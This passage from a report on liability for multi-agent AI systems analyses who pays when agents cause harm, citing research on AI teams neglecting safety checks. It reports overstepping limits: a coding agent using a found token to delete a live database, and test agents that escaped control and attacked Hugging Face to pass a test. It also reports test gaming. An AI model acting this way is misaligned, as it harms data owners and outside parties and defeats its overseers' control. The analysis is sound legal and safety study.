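These shares depend on how the integrator divided the work. With one scanning agent, there are only two orders, and each agent's share is 1/2, or $3,000. With n scanning agents that make the same mistake, the checking agent brings about the deletion unless its error comes first, so its share is n/(n + 1). With nine scanning agents, it would bear 90% of the loss for the same approval. If the integrator had required both marks for a proposal, all three errors would be necessary and each agent would bear $2,000.

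An investigator also has to decide what counts as a separate cause. If one flaw in the shared model produced both marks, it might make more sense to treat them as a single error, which would reduce the checking agent's share to 1/2.

The arithmetic is easy here because the team's rules determine the result of every combination of errors. In a real system, somebody might have to rerun the agents to learn each result. The number of combinations of correct and incorrect conduct grows from eight with three agents to more than a million with 20.

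### When no agent checks

These calculations divide responsibility among acts, but a team may also fail because every agent leaves a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this diffusion of responsibility by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coding agents, all using the same model. They tested five Claude models, running each about 30 times as a single agent and about 30 times as a team.

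One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so the software showed which goal they had favoured. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The pattern partly reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing its model only as a single agent, or by testing on only one task.

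To explain the sepsis gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on catching sepsis. Controlling statistically for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The link was much weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

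The project manager named one coding agent as safety lead, making it responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change any other agent's work. This raised the average share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points, although the effect was uneven for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Adding a written safety specification for the whole team raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

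The clean-up team has a checking agent, but its instructions don't tell it to find out whether a customer still wants an archive. It may check only that the proposal follows the rules. Failure attribution is a search for a faulty step, but the fault here may be a check that no agent was assigned to make. That omission would trace back to the integrator, which wrote the agents' instructions.

### From agents to companies

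The attribution benchmarks also start from a failed task, such as a wrong answer to a question, but a run that harms an outsider may not show up as a failure. The clean-up team finished its work and freed some storage, so the run might be listed as a success in its own records. An agent that broke into Hugging Face and used what it found to pass its test could have received full marks. In such cases an investigator has to start from the harm and work out which run produced it, and these benchmarks do not test that.

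An agent's causal share also does not determine what any company owes. The checking agent cannot be billed for its $4,000 share, and each of the three companies is connected to all three agents, as developer, integrator or operator. Adding up the shares of the agents connected to a company therefore gives the full $6,000 for every company.

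## Deciding who is legally liable

No court can order the checking agent to pay for the lost photos. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the agent has no legal duties to breach because it is not a legal person. LawAI favours giving agents duties but no rights, so that a court could find that an agent had acted unlawfully. But an agent without rights would own no money, so a person or company would still have to pay.

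In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking at full fare. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and made the airline pay, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

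A court can hold a company responsible for an agent's conduct without treating the agent as a person. The law firm Jones Walker describes a paper by Gervais and Nay that separates an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct to people and companies. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, treating them as an expression of Google's own business. When several companies are involved, however, the customer still has to establish which of them is liable and on what grounds.

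### Negligence and the employer analogy

In the US, the usual ground for liability is negligence. The customer must show that a company owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. The breach could be a decision by people, such as letting the agents delete files permanently with no grace period, so the customer doesn't have to show that an agent was careless.

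Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Wrongful deletion is an obvious risk of software that deletes files, but foreseeability is harder to show when an agent does something outside its task. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Cursor coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. The agent hit a problem with its login credentials, found a cloud access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The developer, the integrator and the operator could each argue that they had not foreseen this.

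*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, another LawAI article, argues that developers should not benefit from such an argument, because unpredictability results partly from their own choice to prioritize accuracy and efficiency. It proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the owner of the photos.

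Juries may reach a similar result without any change in the law. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. But Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under a negligence rule, the victim would bear the loss if harm occurred despite such care.

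An employer's liability for its staff avoids this problem because an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, making the deployer liable for what they do just as a company is liable for what its human writers publish.

The analogy to employer liability has three weak points. First, LawAI notes that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duty to breach. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. This test works for the checking agent, since a human who approved a deletion because of one old login date might well have been careless. It works less well for hundreds of agents exchanging messages at machine speed.

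Second, employers are often not liable for what staff do purely for their own purposes. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the intended method, so it could argue that attacking Hugging Face was outside their job. But the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, and an employer can be liable even when an employee does the job in a forbidden way.

Third, it may be unclear which company is the employer. The storage company would naturally be seen as the clean-up team's employer, but this is less obvious if one company's agent recruits another company's agent while the system is running.

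### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), still allows any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The developer therefore could not escape liability by arguing that the scanning agents had acted on their own, but it could still argue that the integrator caused the deletion by letting a single mark trigger a proposal.

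TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They understood its aim but worried that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case, and that defendants could still present evidence in response. The final text expressly protects the three kinds of evidence the opponents listed.

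The law may have little practical effect. The committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable for harm the product causes, so a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Products include software, such as AI systems, even if customers only use it over the internet. The Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

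A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide this, they must consider any ability the product has to keep learning and the effects of other products connected to it. Both factors could matter for a multi-agent system.

Component makers can be liable too. If a defect in a model makes the finished system defective, the victim can claim against both the model's developer and the integrator. They are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can recover the whole loss from either, and the two settle their shares afterwards. Neither can reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm.

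Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form. For a multi-agent system, that might mean an organised account of the run instead of raw logs.

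Courts must also presume that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, courts must presume the causal link. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. Defendants can rebut these presumptions. In most countries they can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

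Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive does not cover data used for work, property used only for work, the defective product itself, or purely financial loss. PocketOS could not claim for its database, and Hugging Face could not claim either, because both are companies. OpenAI was also still testing the model responsible, and a manufacturer has a defence if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

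Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. National laws will also differ. For example, Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, and Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to obtain.

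In 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove, including against companies that use AI but don't develop it. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for new legislation.

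### Who pays for the photo archive

The example record in the photo archive case dates from March 2026, before the new Directive applies. To compare the two systems, suppose instead that the deletion happens in 2027 and that the integrator first supplied the clean-up team that year.

In California, **the storage company** is the easiest party to sue. It has a contract with the customer, although the terms may limit what it owes, and it chose to let agents delete files. A negligence claim would depend partly on whether the company had tested the team on real customer files. In the EU, the Directive does not apply to a company that merely uses a product. The customer could argue that the storage service is a software product that includes the clean-up team, which would make the storage company a manufacturer. If that argument failed, the customer would have to rely on the contract or on national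 negligence law, without the help that the AI Liability Directive would have offered.

**The integrator** is the clearest target in the EU, because it made the finished product. The customer would have to show that people have a right to expect a clean-up tool not to delete files their owners still want. The photos are private data, so the customer could claim the $6,000 cost of recovery. In California, the customer would have to prove that the integrator was careless, for example in letting one mark trigger a proposal. US negligence law often bars claims for purely financial loss between parties with no contract, and courts have not settled whether deleted files count as damaged property.

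**The developer** is the hardest to hold liable. In the EU it counts as a component maker, but an occasional misjudgement may not make a general-purpose model defective. It also has a defence if the defect came from the integrator's design or instructions. In California, it could argue that the harm was not foreseeable and that the integrator was at fault, since AB 316 allows both arguments.

In neither system does the customer need to calculate each agent's causal share. California, like the EU, lets a victim recover a financial loss such as the $6,000 in full from any one of the companies found liable. But some findings about individual agents could still decide which companies are liable:

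| Finding | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Both scanning agents misread accurate data in the same way | Suggests a flaw in the shared model, which strengthens the case against the developer |
| The integrator never told the checking agent to look at the account | Strengthens the case against the integrator and supports the developer's defence |
| The storage company's database contained the wrong login date | Suggests that the agents worked properly and the storage company was careless |
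| The storage company had altered the team's settings | Strengthens the case against the storage company, which might become a manufacturer under EU law if the change was substantial |

The same findings would matter again when the companies divided the damages among themselves. A court might then consider how much each agent contributed to the harm, but it would also weigh how careless each company had been.

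### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The suit accuses OpenAI of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return improperly obtained money, surrender any resulting profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

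The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, or about $44 million if each of the roughly 17,600 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack did.

The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately left out the safeguards it uses in public releases, and relied on a flawed testing environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. This argument places the fault in decisions people made before the attack, so the state may not need to prove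 what each of the 700 agents did.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. His first point could count against OpenAI, since a court could easily find that a risk known to every major lab was foreseeable.

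The case will not show how courts would divide liability between companies, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the agents. It also will not decide what OpenAI owes Hugging Face, because the state is suing on behalf of the public.

### Proposals for reform

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue this approach would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents address who pays for the actions of rogue agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Congress was drafting bills in October. Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced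 AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The law professor Gabriel Weil also wants to use liability, but thinks the law must change first. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for reforms to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, and Weil argues that AI developers should too.

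Even strict liability has limited effect on a company that could never pay for the harm it risks. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil gives the example of an AI disaster that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the developer and leave victims with little compensation. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the actual loss, in smaller cases where the company's conduct also risked a much larger disaster. Punitive damages might then apply to an attack by escaped agents but not to the loss of a photo archive. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly recommends strict liability for some AI harms and wider punitive damages, and adds compulsory insurance for certain uses.

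Others see less need to change the law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits traditional legal rules.

Ramakrishnan makes a different objection in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, arguing that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, although society depends heavily on them to do so. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating properly. Strict liability might weaken the incentive to avoid investigating, because companies would be liable even for dangers they did not know about. But punitive damages could restore that incentive if courts reserved them for companies that knew about the danger.

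ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers liability and two alternatives to it. Companies could receive immunity in return for audits, or a no-fault scheme could compensate victims without deciding which company was to blame. But unless a no-fault scheme charged riskier companies more, they would have little reason to improve.

Model developers may be the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. In the photo archive case, the developer has no contract with the customer and can blame the integrator's design.

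In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) analyse US liability using principal-agent theory, in which one party delegates work to another that it cannot fully observe. They point out that companies selling agents largely get their models from outside providers. These companies may therefore be unable to explain why an agent acted as it did, even though customers hold them responsible. The theory helps identify who delegated what, but it fits the law imperfectly because an AI agent cannot owe duties to the company it works for.

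A LawAI commentary defends liability on the grounds that people can trace AI harms, if imperfectly, to particular systems and the companies behind them. Multi-agent systems make that tracing harder. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan considers a system in which agents from three companies choose one another while it is running. Product liability law assumes that a manufacturer chose the components in advance, but here no person chose the combination. She argues that without a record of each handoff between agents, a victim may be unable to prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing fault.

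Anita Srinivasan proposes mandatory handoff records, verifiable agent IDs, and explicit rules for dividing liability. These rules could include joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption against the developer of the agent that coordinates the others.

The clean-up team is an easier case, because the integrator chose all three agents in advance. Joint and several liability would also let the customer recover the full loss without a precise division of fault. But the customer would still have to show that each company it sued was liable, and the companies would need evidence to settle how much each should pay. The presumption would not help, because no agent coordinates the clean-up team.

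Missing records would also limit an EU court, which can order a company to disclose only evidence it has. If an outside auditing firm ran the checking agent and kept no record of what it examined, it would have nothing to disclose. The customer might still benefit from the presumption for complex cases, but the integrator could struggle to prove that the auditing firm should share the cost.
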